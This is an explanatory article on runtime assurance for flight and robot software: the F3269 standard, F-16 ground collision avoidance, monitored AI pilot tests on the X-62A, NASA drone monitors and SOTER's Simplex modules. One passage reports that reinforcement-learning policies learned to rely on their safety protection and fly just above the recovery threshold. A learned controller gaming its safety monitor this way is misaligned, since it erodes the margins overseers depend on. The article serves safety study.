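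The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the standards it recognizes for light unmanned aircraft in a table titled *Formulation of means of compliance to SpecialCondition Light UAS*. In November 2025, the table did not include F3269. For keeping aircraft inside their permitted area, as ALAADy does, it instead listed EASA's own method and a draft European standard.

Guidance on machine learning is still developing. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* recommends using industry standards where appropriate and starting with low-risk applications, and F3269 would suit both principles. Pham (2024), the agency's chief scientist for AI, listed runtime assurance under supporting research in the presentation *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in July 2026 that both agencies were still preparing guidance,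 with continuous monitoring among its themes. Monitoring alone is weaker than runtime assurance because it can detect a bad command but not replace it.

Researchers have adopted the standard more readily. NASA researchers drew on the 2017 edition in work on a highly autonomous aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which is about control barrier functions in an F-16, cites Nagarajan and colleagues' paper.

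### Criticisms

F3269 requires designers to compute the coverage, which is the main difficulty for most plants, but gives no method for doing so. It sets no safety margin or maximum rate of false alarms, and it does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that much of this was deliberate. The committee wanted to require results and let designers choose how to achieve them, because a flight controller and a propulsion system need different solutions. Nagarajan and colleagues also concede that choosing between several monitors and recoveries needs more research. Their explanation justifies leaving the method open, but F3269 also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. One manufacturer could support its coverage with a mathematical proof and another with a few thousand simulations, and the regulator would have to judge each case separately.

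*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) raises a more basic objection. Deciding when to intervene can involve uncertainty, and the decision logic may then be a complex function, perhaps a learned one. Assuring the protection would then be at least as hard as assuring the function it protects. A geofence avoids this problem because its monitor only compares a position with a boundary, but predicting whether another aircraft is about to turn is much harder. F3269 states that some uses may not fit its architecture, but it gives no test for recognizing them.

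The same work points out that designers have to choose carefully where the complex function ends. Suppose a neural network finds the runway in camera images and steers toward it. If the monitor needs the runway's position and only the network can supply it, designers have to assure that part of the network as strictly as the monitor. Range checks in the input manager don't remove this requirement, because a plausible position may still be wrong. The input manager needs an independent source, such as a surveyed runway position combined with satellite navigation.

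The appendixes also treat pilots inconsistently. In the ground-collision example, the pilot is the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. In the machine-learning autopilot example, the pilot is the second recovery function, although the standard defines every recovery function as assured. Both roles can be reasonable, since a pilot who might miss a mountain at night could still notice an autopilot flying badly. But F3269 gives no criteria for when a person counts as assured, which matters for any design that relies on a human as the final fallback.

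## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) briefly takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It is the best-documented runtime assurance system in service, and its primary controller is a human pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014.

The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is disoriented, unconscious or too focused on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Engineers had earlier given the F-16 six warning systems, but Air Force Magazine reports that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and alert pilots often ignored the warnings or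 switched them off because they seemed to come too early.

### One cycle

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation supply the aircraft's position, and the software repeats the following steps:

1. It scans the map around the aircraft's present and predicted position and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points.
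2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now.
3. It compares this path with the terrain profile, raised by a safety buffer.
4. If the two intersect, the aircraft rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which means that the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight in lift.
5. Once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, the software ends the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

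This is an implicit check with a single fixed maneuver. Earlier systems often used height above the ground as their trigger, which works badly because the height needed depends heavily on the dive. If the aircraft dives at angle γ and speed v and then pulls up with a load factor of n, at constant speed, it loses a height of

(v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

before it is level. The table applies this to an aircraft at 250 m/s, about 490 knots, that first needs one second to roll upright.

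| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll | Height lost in the 5 g pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 125 m | 210 m | 335 m |
| 60° | 217 m | 750 m | 967 m |

A trigger at 967 m would interrupt many harmless shallow dives, but one at 335 m would be far too late in a steep dive.

The 5 g pull is also less than the F-16 can do. A conscious pilot can pull back on the stick and recover sooner, as the first pilot saved by the system did at 7 g. In the 60° example, 7 g would reduce the height lost in the pull from 750 to 510 m. The recoverable region of the automatic maneuver is therefore smaller than the viability kernel. The advantage of the automatic maneuver is that pilots already know it from training.

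### The 1.5-second criterion

The designers measured urgency by the time available, which is how long a recovery can be delayed and still avoid the ground. They then had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots not to find it a nuisance.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the maneuver. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the anxiety ratings helped identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Under the resulting criterion, an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an attentive pilot would already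 have pulled up.

The 1.5-second limit has to apply to the start of the recovery, as Hobbs and colleagues define it, rather than to the time before impact, as Air Force Magazine describes it. In the 60° dive, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact is 325 m up and needs 967 m to recover.

The designers set the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. In the 60° example, the aircraft would then clear the ground by 54 to 173 m. An attentive pilot has at least 0.7 seconds to act before the system does. According to Lyons and colleagues, the same time limit suits every type of aircraft because the recovery path calculation already includes how well each type can maneuver.

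### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues concede that this order looks odd for a collision avoidance system but report that it was critical to pilots' acceptance. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts avoiding nuisance warnings ahead of recovering the aircraft.

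False fly-ups matter mainly because the pilot can switch the system off. One pilot in a study of its development thought that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Suppose a very cautious version prevented every ground collision while it was on, but annoyed pilots enough that they switched it off on a tenth of their flights. It would prevent about 90% of collisions, fewer than a version that stays on and misses 2% of them.

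Avoiding harm comes first because a false activation endangers an aircraft that was safe. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* describes a system that switches itself off when it cannot verify whether the aircraft is upright, because pulling up while inverted would fly the aircraft into the ground.

The first two requirements lead to several interlocks. The recovery must not activate during landing, when the pilot intends to descend to the ground, or during aerial refueling, when a tanker is close by. It must also stay off at very low speeds and at excessively high angles of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a 5 g pull needs at least √5 (about 2.2) times the minimum speed for level flight. The system must warn the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for a recovery.

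Integrity monitoring uses hardware and software tests to check for failures in the navigation system and other components that collision avoidance depends on. The automatic recovery is unavailable while such a failure lasts.

Pilots can choose between a "norm" mode, whose buffers suit most flying, and a "min" mode, whose smaller buffers give less protection but let them fly very low without nuisance activations. They can also interrupt a recovery. Two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as the aircraft approaches an activation, so the takeover rarely surprises the pilot.

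Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The lack of false alarms mattered most, followed by the system's reliability, the chevrons and the familiar maneuver. These pilots were experienced and had seen the system work repeatedly, so ordinary squadrons might have been harder to convince. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust the system too much could fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to judge how low they can go.

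### The operating record

Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those fly-ups were a fair sample of real emergencies, the failure rate for recoveries would be below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. But they were planned tests, so they provide little evidence about emergencies the test team did not think of.

The best-known save happened over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and a cockpit warning called out the altitude, but the student did not respond before Auto GCAS started the recovery. Fighter Sweep puts the start of the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The student regained consciousness during the recovery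 and pulled harder, and the aircraft leveled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In an account quoted by AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he remembered starting the practice fight and then waking up as if in bed. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) lists it as the fourth confirmed save.

Counting an event as a save means judging what would have happened without the system. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot whose F-16 had no automatic ground collision avoidance system also fainted and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, but woke after repeated calls from another pilot and landed safely. The Arizona student might conceivably have recovered by himself too, although he had far less time left to do so.

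*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, puts the official count at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, now claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and the head of its Israeli subsidiary gave the same figures in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

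AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe the system as designed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents, so the figure is a design goal, and a dozen saves are too few to confirm it in service.

The documented losses mostly involve aircraft without the system. A crash in 2001 killed a photographer and the pilot flying with him, whose squadron later tested Auto GCAS. The squadron's commander said an automatic fly-up could have saved them, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Two more F-16 pilots died in late 2014, just as the Air Force was starting to install Auto GCAS. One became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other on a landing approach in the Middle East. A pilot whom the system saved soon afterwards wrote that it might have prevented both crashes. The second is less certain, because the system must not activate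 during landings and might already have been inhibited.

Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, before its fleet had received Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former F-16 instructor who warned against blaming the system's absence for the loss too quickly. Auto GCAS takes data from the mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed.

### Other aircraft and moving obstacles

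Auto GCAS is a software update on newer F-16s, but older ones have analog flight control computers with no software to modify, so engineers had to add digital processor cards to them. Taiwan's jets are older models, which is partly why installation there is planned to run from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027.

Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, and the F-35 program expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. The F-22 has a simpler variant that also recovers automatically but uses a preset altitude instead of a terrain map, so it can't adjust for rising ground. The US Navy is about to start installing Auto GCAS on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015)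 adapts the idea to a small unmanned aircraft. A heavily loaded transport may be unable to climb over a mountain, so researchers have considered turning it aside instead.

Preventing collisions between aircraft required a different design. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) chooses among nine maneuvers: pushing the nose down, locking the controls on the present course, and seven combinations of roll and pull. The aircraft exchange data through pods that F-16s often carry in training, and their computers coordinate which maneuver each aircraft flies. This works for exercises, where most such collisions occur, but it can't protect an F-16 from an aircraft without a pod, such as the Cessna that collided with an F-16 in July 2015.

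A system that avoids ground collisions can cause a midair collision, since pulling up may put the aircraft in another's path, and a system that avoids midair collisions can likewise steer an aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin and the US government have therefore developed and flight-tested Auto ICAS, which combines the two systems. They project that it would save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years.

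### From a pilot to a learned controller

Auto GCAS shows that the central idea of runtime assurance works in practice. Its monitor works the same way whoever or whatever is flying, so the same recovery could protect an aircraft from a neural network's mistakes.

The system's favorable record depends partly on how seldom pilots need it. More than 600 F-16s had it by 2016, so a dozen saves correspond to roughly one per 500 aircraft-years of service. If the system failed in 2% of emergencies, an aircraft would crash about once every 25,000 aircraft-years. If a learned controller headed for the ground once every ten flight hours, an aircraft with the same backup and the same 2% failure rate would crash about once every 500 flight hours.

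A learned controller may rely on the recovery system more than pilots do. Pilots avoid the ground to stay alive, and they normally pull up before the system has to. A policy trained to maximize a reward won't learn to do the same unless the reward encourages it. If flying low earns points, the policy may learn to fly just above the height at which the recovery starts, or to rely on the recovery to pull up. Several of the policies trained by Hamilton and colleagues came to depend on their protection in this way. The 98% figure is also based on accidents that human pilots had, and a network may reach the ground from positions in which no pilot has ever put an aircraft.

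The interlocks are a bigger obstacle. When Auto GCAS switches itself off for a landing or because a sensor has failed, a trained pilot is still flying, so doing nothing is usually the safer choice. If an unverified network were flying instead, the same rule would leave the aircraft without a trusted controller.

The requirements would also rank differently for an uncrewed aircraft, because early recoveries couldn't annoy a pilot and designers needn't let the network turn the protection off. They could start recoveries well before the 1.5-second limit and accept some loss of performance for larger buffers. Operators would still object if the protection kept ruining missions, but they could measure that loss, whereas the 1995 criterion had to be based on what pilots found comfortable.

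Avoiding the ground is unusually easy because terrain doesn't move. Engineers can map it before the flight and add a buffer to cover errors in the map. Predicting a collision then depends almost entirely on the aircraft's own motion, which its manufacturer knows well. Learned controllers in traffic have to avoid people and vehicles whose movements aren't known in advance, and most of these carry no equipment for coordinating maneuvers with the controller.

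## Flight tests of AI pilots and autonomous aircraft

Since December 2022, machine-learning agents have flown a real fighter, the X-62A VISTA. This is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to imitate other aircraft and test flight software. Several kinds of protection can restrain such an agent, and they offer very different levels of assurance:

- Human override means that a safety pilot watches the agent and can disconnect it.
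- A flight-envelope limit caps a command, such as the g-force, at the same value in every situation.
- A geofence is only a boundary, and protects nothing unless some system turns the aircraft back in time.
- Only runtime assurance combines an automatic monitor with a verified backup or filter.

### Learned agents with a safety pilot aboard

Many of the agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. According to DARPA (2023), the program aims for autonomy that people can trust, with dogfighting as the test problem. In August 2020, one agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. ACE and AFRL's own program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, shared 12 AI flight tests on the X-62A between December 1 and 16, 2022, by AFRL's count.

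In 2023 the agents fought a crewed F-16. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights, with exchanges at 1,200 mph less than half a mile apart. Safety pilots had an on/off switch and never needed to take over. Edwards Air Force Base, where the dogfights took place, also states that the pilots could disengage the AI independently but never did so during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always aboard, and that nobody touched the controls on a May 2024 flight carrying the Secretary of the Air Force.

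Human override is weak protection against a sudden mistake at close range. If 1,200 mph was the aircraft's closing speed, they would cover half a mile in 1.5 seconds, during which the safety pilot would have to notice the error, disengage the agent and maneuver. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) credits the agents themselves with staying inside the airspace boundaries. It is unclear from these accounts whether an automatic monitor also checked the agents' commands, so the dogfights can't count as documented runtime assurance.

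The flights also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A lacks real-world sensors and has not faced uncooperative adversaries. A successor program, AIR, plans to add several agents and incomplete information. The paper also describes how a team trained a new type of network for live flight on the X-62A within six months.

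*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would control the wingman in a formation. Runtime assurance would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The plan allowed only daytime flights without adversaries, and the team would simulate every scenario first. These precautions are sensible, but they also make the network less likely to behave in ways that test the runtime assurance monitor.

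### Guardrails: a pilot against the filter

The best-documented automatic protection on the X-62A is software called Guardrails. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes 14 tests during five flights in September 2024, in which a pilot deliberately flew toward a set of limits and the software kept the jet inside them. The paper's introduction also mentions supervising AI-based controllers, but a human gave the commands in every flight test.

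Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, which flies a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. It works as follows:

1. It converts the pilot's stick inputs into a requested roll rate and load factor, the number of g the pilot feels.
2. It simulates the backup turn from the present state, using a simplified model with eight variables.
3. It finds the smallest safety margin h along the simulated path, and also checks that the turn finishes within the simulated time.
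4. It gives the backup a weight of σ = e^(−βh), or 1 if h is zero or less, and mixes the two commands.

The constant β determines how early the backup takes effect. If σ is 50% at a margin of 500 feet, it is 25% at 1,000 feet and about 6% at 2,000 feet. If the pilot pushes the nose down with 0.5 g and the backup requests 1.5 g, the blended command is 0.75 g at 1,000 feet and 1 g at 500 feet.

At the edge of the safe region, σ is 1 and only the backup controller flies the aircraft. The proof relies on this, and also assumes that the model is exact and that the blend adjusts continuously. Unlike the other filters that simulate a recovery, Guardrails doesn't require sensitivity calculations, which makes it practical for an aircraft model.

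Guardrails kept the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g in the simplest test, while the pilot pulled hard for more. This flight-envelope limit involved no simulated recovery. The measured load factor still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the model's.

The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against each in turn, and the aircraft stayed between them. The weight σ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. Near the limits, the aircraft oscillated gently. As it approached a limit, the backup pushed it away, which gave the pilot more control, and the pilot then pushed it back. A faster rise in σ would have reduced the oscillation, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more authority. Guardrails also began to intervene quite far from the floor.

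In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at a virtual wall. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails began to bank the jet and turned it parallel to the wall. The pilot spent another 25 seconds trying to roll toward the wall, but σ stayed close to 1 and the jet held its course. A jet flying at 200 m/s in a 60° bank turns with a radius of 2.4 km and takes 37 seconds to turn 180 degrees.

The hardest tests combined all three limits. In one, Guardrails banked the jet to 75° to avoid the wall and returned control when the pilot turned away. The pilot then turned back toward the wall while descending, and Guardrails intervened again. When the pilot pulled up hard at the altitude floor, Guardrails allowed the pull but capped the command at 4 g. The cap left little room, because a level turn at 75° needs 1/cos 75°, or 3.9 g.

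The paper reports a 100% success rate, not counting the small g-force violations as failures. Even if the 14 tests were a random sample of emergencies, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. But each test is more informative than an uneventful flight, because the pilot was trying to defeat the protection.

The tests also revealed a hazard that the chosen limits didn't cover. The jet sometimes lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails couldn't predict this because the model had no equation for airspeed. The backup itself depends on speed, because a level turn at a 60° bank needs 2 g, which the wings can produce only at 1.4 times the minimum speed for level flight or faster.

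*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related simulation in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning replaced the pilot. The network flew a detailed model of the X-62A toward another aircraft, and a safety filter supplied the evasive maneuver.

### NASA's monitors for unmanned aircraft

Mark Skoog, who had worked on Auto GCAS for NASA, led the agency's development of the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). EVAA has a separate monitor for each hazard, such as hitting the ground or leaving the permitted airspace. Its Moral Compass component gives control to the task with the most serious consequences. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, protecting people comes before protecting property, and both come before the mission. EVAA may fly a drone into the ground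 if that is the only way to avoid a crewed aircraft. This ranking gives engineers a clear rule for conflicts between recoveries, but how well it works depends on how accurately the monitors estimate the consequences.

Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* explains how EVAA extends the 2017 edition of the aviation standard. EVAA uses several monitors and has a second switch that keeps the monitors working in an emergency after their data has degraded. Auto GCAS, by contrast, switches itself off after some sensor failures. EVAA also uses the aircraft's existing autopilot to fly the recoveries, so engineers need only a coupler that translates each requested maneuver into autopilot commands, but they have to trust the autopilot.

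Skoog (2017) reports in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development and Flight Demonstration* that flight tests on a small drone began in May 2017. The primary controller was an ordinary waypoint-following program, and a safety pilot had a separate control link. A later presentation, Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, shows a flight near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Control passed among the waypoint program, the geofence and ground collision avoidance, so independent monitors could share one aircraft. Neither presentation gives the number of interventions.

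The next phase was to use a larger drone, the HQ-90. NASA reports that the pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests, so the published results for that phase come from simulators.

A team at NASA's Langley Research Center gives far more detail about its tests in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The team's framework supervised the commercial autopilot of an eight-rotor drone. The table shows the main triggers and responses.

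| Hazard | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Closer than 50 feet | Hover |
| Battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too much position error | Land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link | Signal lost | Land at an assigned point |
| Geofence | Drone would cross the boundary if it lost all power now | Land immediately |
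| Loss of control | Depends on its likelihood and the danger to people below | Continue, land at an assigned point or land immediately |

In the first 61 flights, the system only recorded what it would have done. In the next 54, it sent its commands to the autopilot. The team used virtual buildings and crowds to create several hazards per flight. After each intervention, the pilot flew the drone past the hazard and restarted the route.

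Each response was a mode of the same commercial autopilot the system was supervising. If the autopilot's software freezes, the command to land goes to the component that has failed. F3269 requires an assured recovery function, but here the recovery relied on the autopilot, even though the monitoring was independent of it. The tests also didn't evaluate how well the autopilot performed after it changed modes. Another component, which the team developed with formal methods, could reject invalid commands, but it never did so in flight because all the commands were valid.

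The monitor compared the drone's position with the obstacles twice a second, so the fixed 50-foot threshold has to cover up to half a second of flight plus the stopping distance. If the drone can brake at 2 m/s², 50 feet is enough only up to about 6.9 m/s. A faster drone would need a threshold that grows with speed, like the switching condition for the car.

### Watchdogs for autonomous flight software

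At Eglin Air Force Base in July 2023, engineers deliberately gave a small unmanned aircraft, the Osprey MK III, a route that crossed its airspace boundary. Each time it approached the boundary, a watchdog disengaged the autonomy software and sent the aircraft to a preset point. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* reports five flights over three days, totaling 2.7 hours. The aircraft turned back because the watchdog took control from the autonomy software, although the article concludes that the aircraft's AI made the right decision. The setup has the structure of runtime assurance, but successful returns from a few approaches don't prove that the aircraft could return from all of them.

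The watchdog can also change what the autonomy software perceives, so engineers can expose the software to apparent dangers while the real aircraft is safe. Hobbs and colleagues list testing new controllers on real hardware among the main benefits of runtime assurance. Their own spacecraft examples and the docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues are simulations, so neither provides flight evidence.

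Shield AI, a defense company, is developing protection based on the 2021 edition of F3269 for Hivemind, its autonomous flight software. Skoog now leads the partner company. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes three stages of testing that year:

- In June, a ground-collision monitor on a Cessna 170 issued "Pull Up" alerts. This tested the monitor but not an automatic recovery.
- In August, Hivemind flew a remote-control aircraft toward simulated terrain, and the protection intervened. This was runtime assurance with the autonomy software in the loop.
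- In November, a Bearhawk 5 aircraft flew four scenarios with other air traffic and another in which it had to avoid both traffic and terrain.

This account comes from the company and doesn't include the number of runs or false alarms. In the November flights, the system detected other aircraft by their radio broadcasts, so detecting aircraft that don't broadcast is left for the next phase. Shield AI intends to use the protection on aircraft as large as collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. Success on small, slow aircraft doesn't show that it will work on jets, which need far more space to recover.

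DARPA's Assured Autonomy program applied runtime assurance to an aircraft that taxis using a neural network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes monitors that respond to unexpected as well as unsafe behavior. Later work in this line included a flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network with runtime assurance.

Reliable Robotics, a civil cargo developer that flew an uncrewed Cessna Caravan in 2023, has also tested automatic collision avoidance in a series of flights for the FAA. The tests used remote pilots and simulated traffic near airports, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026). Sampson (2026), in *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft*, identifies the underlying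 algorithm as ACAS X. The flights provide evidence about one kind of monitor and its maneuvers but did not test it supervising a learned pilot.

### What few interventions mean

If a safety pilot never has to take over, the agent may be safe, the tests may have avoided difficult situations, or there may have been too few flights for a rare mistake to appear. The ACE flights aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An agent that made a dangerous mistake on one flight in 20 would still have a 34% chance of completing 21 flights without making one. If an automatic monitor was present but never had to act, the flights provided little evidence that it would have worked.

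The tests that did challenge a monitor mostly had something other than a learned agent in control.

| Test | Primary controller | Was the protection challenged? |
|---|---|---|
| ACE dogfights | Machine-learning agents | No takeovers by the safety pilots |
| Guardrails | Human pilot | Yes, deliberately |
| EVAA on a small drone | Waypoint program | Yes, by conflicting hazards |
| Langley drone | Commercial autopilot | Yes, several times per flight |
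| Eglin watchdog | Autonomy software on a forbidden route | Yes, deliberately |
| Shield AI, August 2025 | Hivemind | Yes, with simulated terrain |

Results with a human pilot don't fully carry over to a learned agent, even though the safety proof allows any primary controller. The Guardrails backup assumes that the aircraft is banked less than 90° when the turn begins. A dogfighting agent may roll upside down, and the proof doesn't cover that case. A network could also alternate between extreme commands faster than a person can move the stick, which would be a harder test of a filter that assumes continuous correction.

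A more convincing test would put a learned agent in control and inject faults near the edge of the recoverable region. The safety pilot would let the backup finish each recovery unless the aircraft was in real danger, because after an early takeover no one could tell whether the backup would have worked. Engineers could also publish how close the aircraft came to the switching threshold on every flight, so that readers could see whether the agent had come close enough to test the monitor, even on flights without interventions.

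## Runtime assurance in robot software

Mobile robot software usually consists of several separate programs. One estimates the robot's position from sensor data, another plans a route as a series of waypoints, and a third turns the next waypoint into motor commands. These programs run at different rates and fail in different ways. For example, the planner may choose a route that runs into a building, or the motor controller may overshoot a corner on a good route.

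A single Simplex switch around the whole robot would need a backup that replaces all these programs together and a decision module that predicts their combined behavior. Phan, Yang and colleagues explain in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* that separate switches under central control are no easier. If each of n components has a primary and a backup version, the robot can run in 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination needs its own recoverable region, so ten components would need 1,024 regions.

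### SOTER's modules

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming language and compiler for robots that puts a small, self-contained Simplex switch around each unverified program. A SOTER program consists of nodes, processes that run at fixed intervals. Each node reads messages from some named channels, called topics, and publishes its results on others. The Robot Operating System (ROS), the standard platform for robot software, works in a similar way, and SOTER's compiler produces C code that runs on it.

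A SOTER module contains an unverified node, a safe node and a decision module that runs once every Δ seconds. The programmer also defines two sets of states. The robot must never leave the larger set, φ_safe. The smaller set, φ_safer, lies inside it and determines when the unverified node may regain control. The decision module applies two rules:

- If the unverified node is in control and any possible commands could take the robot out of φ_safe within 2Δ, the safe node takes over.
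- If the safe node is in control and the robot is in φ_safer, the unverified node takes over again.

The forecast covers two periods because the next check is one period away and the safe node must still have time to act after that check. With Δ = 0.1 s, the car from the earlier examples would have to start braking 38.3 m from the wall instead of 35.3 m.

The safety proof applies only to a well-formed module, which has to meet these conditions:

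- Both nodes run at least once every Δ and publish on the same topics.
- The safe node, once in control, keeps the robot in φ_safe for ever.
- From anywhere in φ_safe, the safe node eventually brings the robot into φ_safer and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From φ_safer, no commands can take the robot out of φ_safe within 2Δ.

None of these conditions concerns the unverified node's code, although engineers must know the full range of commands it can give. The compiler generates the decision module, but engineers need separate reachability tools to design the safe node and calculate the sets.

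The safe node must be able to keep the robot in φ_safe forever, so φ_safe has to be a recoverable region. Desai and colleagues describe their drone's φ_safe as the space free of obstacles, but that is only the constraint set. To be recoverable, φ_safe must also limit the drone's speed near obstacles.

The rule for returning control to the unverified node guarantees that the node will keep it for only one period. For the drone, Desai and colleagues chose the largest φ_safer that the conditions allow. This makes the thresholds for taking control from the unverified node and returning it the same, so there is no hysteresis to prevent chatter. A smaller φ_safer would reduce chatter but leave the slower safe node in control for longer.

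### A bad waypoint and a bad thrust command

Programmers can combine SOTER modules if no two of them share a node or publish on the same topic. Each module's proof allows for any behavior by the rest of the system, so if every module is well-formed, all their guarantees hold together.

A drone surveying a city under a learned planner could use the three modules that Desai and colleagues used. The planner module checks routes, the battery module passes a route on or triggers a landing, and the motion module controls thrust.

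The planner now chooses a waypoint on the far side of an apartment block, and the direct route runs through the building. The planner module compares the route with a map of obstacles, rejects it and uses a route from the safe planner. The motion module would not have intervened yet, because the drone is far from the building. Without the planner module, the motion module would stop the drone from hitting the wall but then return control to a program that was still steering it toward the same waypoint. The drone could fly back and forth in front of the building until the battery module landed it.

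On another flight, the planned route is safe, but the motor controller commands full thrust toward a wall beside the route. The route passes the planner module's check, so only the motion module can prevent the crash. In SOTER's example code, this module has a Δ of 150 ms, so it checks 0.3 s ahead. If the drone is flying at 8 m/s and can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s², it could cover 2.6 m in that time and then need 10.6 m more to stop. The safe node therefore has to take over about 13 m from the wall. A planner module that ran every two seconds would be too slow, because the drone covers 16 m between checks even at constant speed.

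If the planner sends the drone to the wrong address by a safe route, no module intervenes, because the mistake breaks no safety rule. The exception is a trip too long for the battery, in which case the battery module would land the drone.

### The drone experiments

Desai and colleagues tested the motion module with the motor controller of PX4, an open-source autopilot, as the unverified node. With PX4 alone, the drone took 10 s on average to fly between four points, but it sometimes overshot into obstacles. With the safe controller alone it took 24 s, and with the SOTER module 14 s. The module's protection therefore added 4 s to the flight, compared with 14 s for using the safe controller all the time.

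For the planner module, bugs were planted in a standard route-planning algorithm so that some routes crossed obstacles. The battery module lands the drone if the most wasteful possible commands over the next 2Δ could leave too little charge to descend from its maximum height. It returns control only when the charge is above 85%.

In the longest test, a simulated drone flew about 1,505 km between random points in 104 hours, with no wind and only stationary obstacles that were on the map. Safe nodes took control 109 times, and the unverified nodes were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times because the safe node ran too late. Desai and colleagues report no matching test without protection, so it is unclear how many crashes SOTER prevented. They also ran the generated code on a real drone.

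### Contracts between modules

SOTER does not cover cases in which one module's backup works only if another module also switches. Desai and colleagues left such coordinated switching for future work, but Phan and colleagues make it central to their component-based Simplex. They give each component an assume-guarantee contract, under which it guarantees a property as long as certain assumptions about the other components hold. For example, if navigation guarantees p, and mission planning guarantees q whenever p holds, the two together guarantee q.

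One example is a rover that has to visit a list of targets without a map of obstacles or power stations. When the battery runs low, the backup mission planner sends the rover back to the last power station it passed. The rover's ordinary navigation program might use too much energy on the way, so navigation has to switch to its own backup at the same time. That backup retraces the recorded path and guarantees that the return takes at most (1 + ε) times the energy of the outward trip, where ε allows for steering errors.

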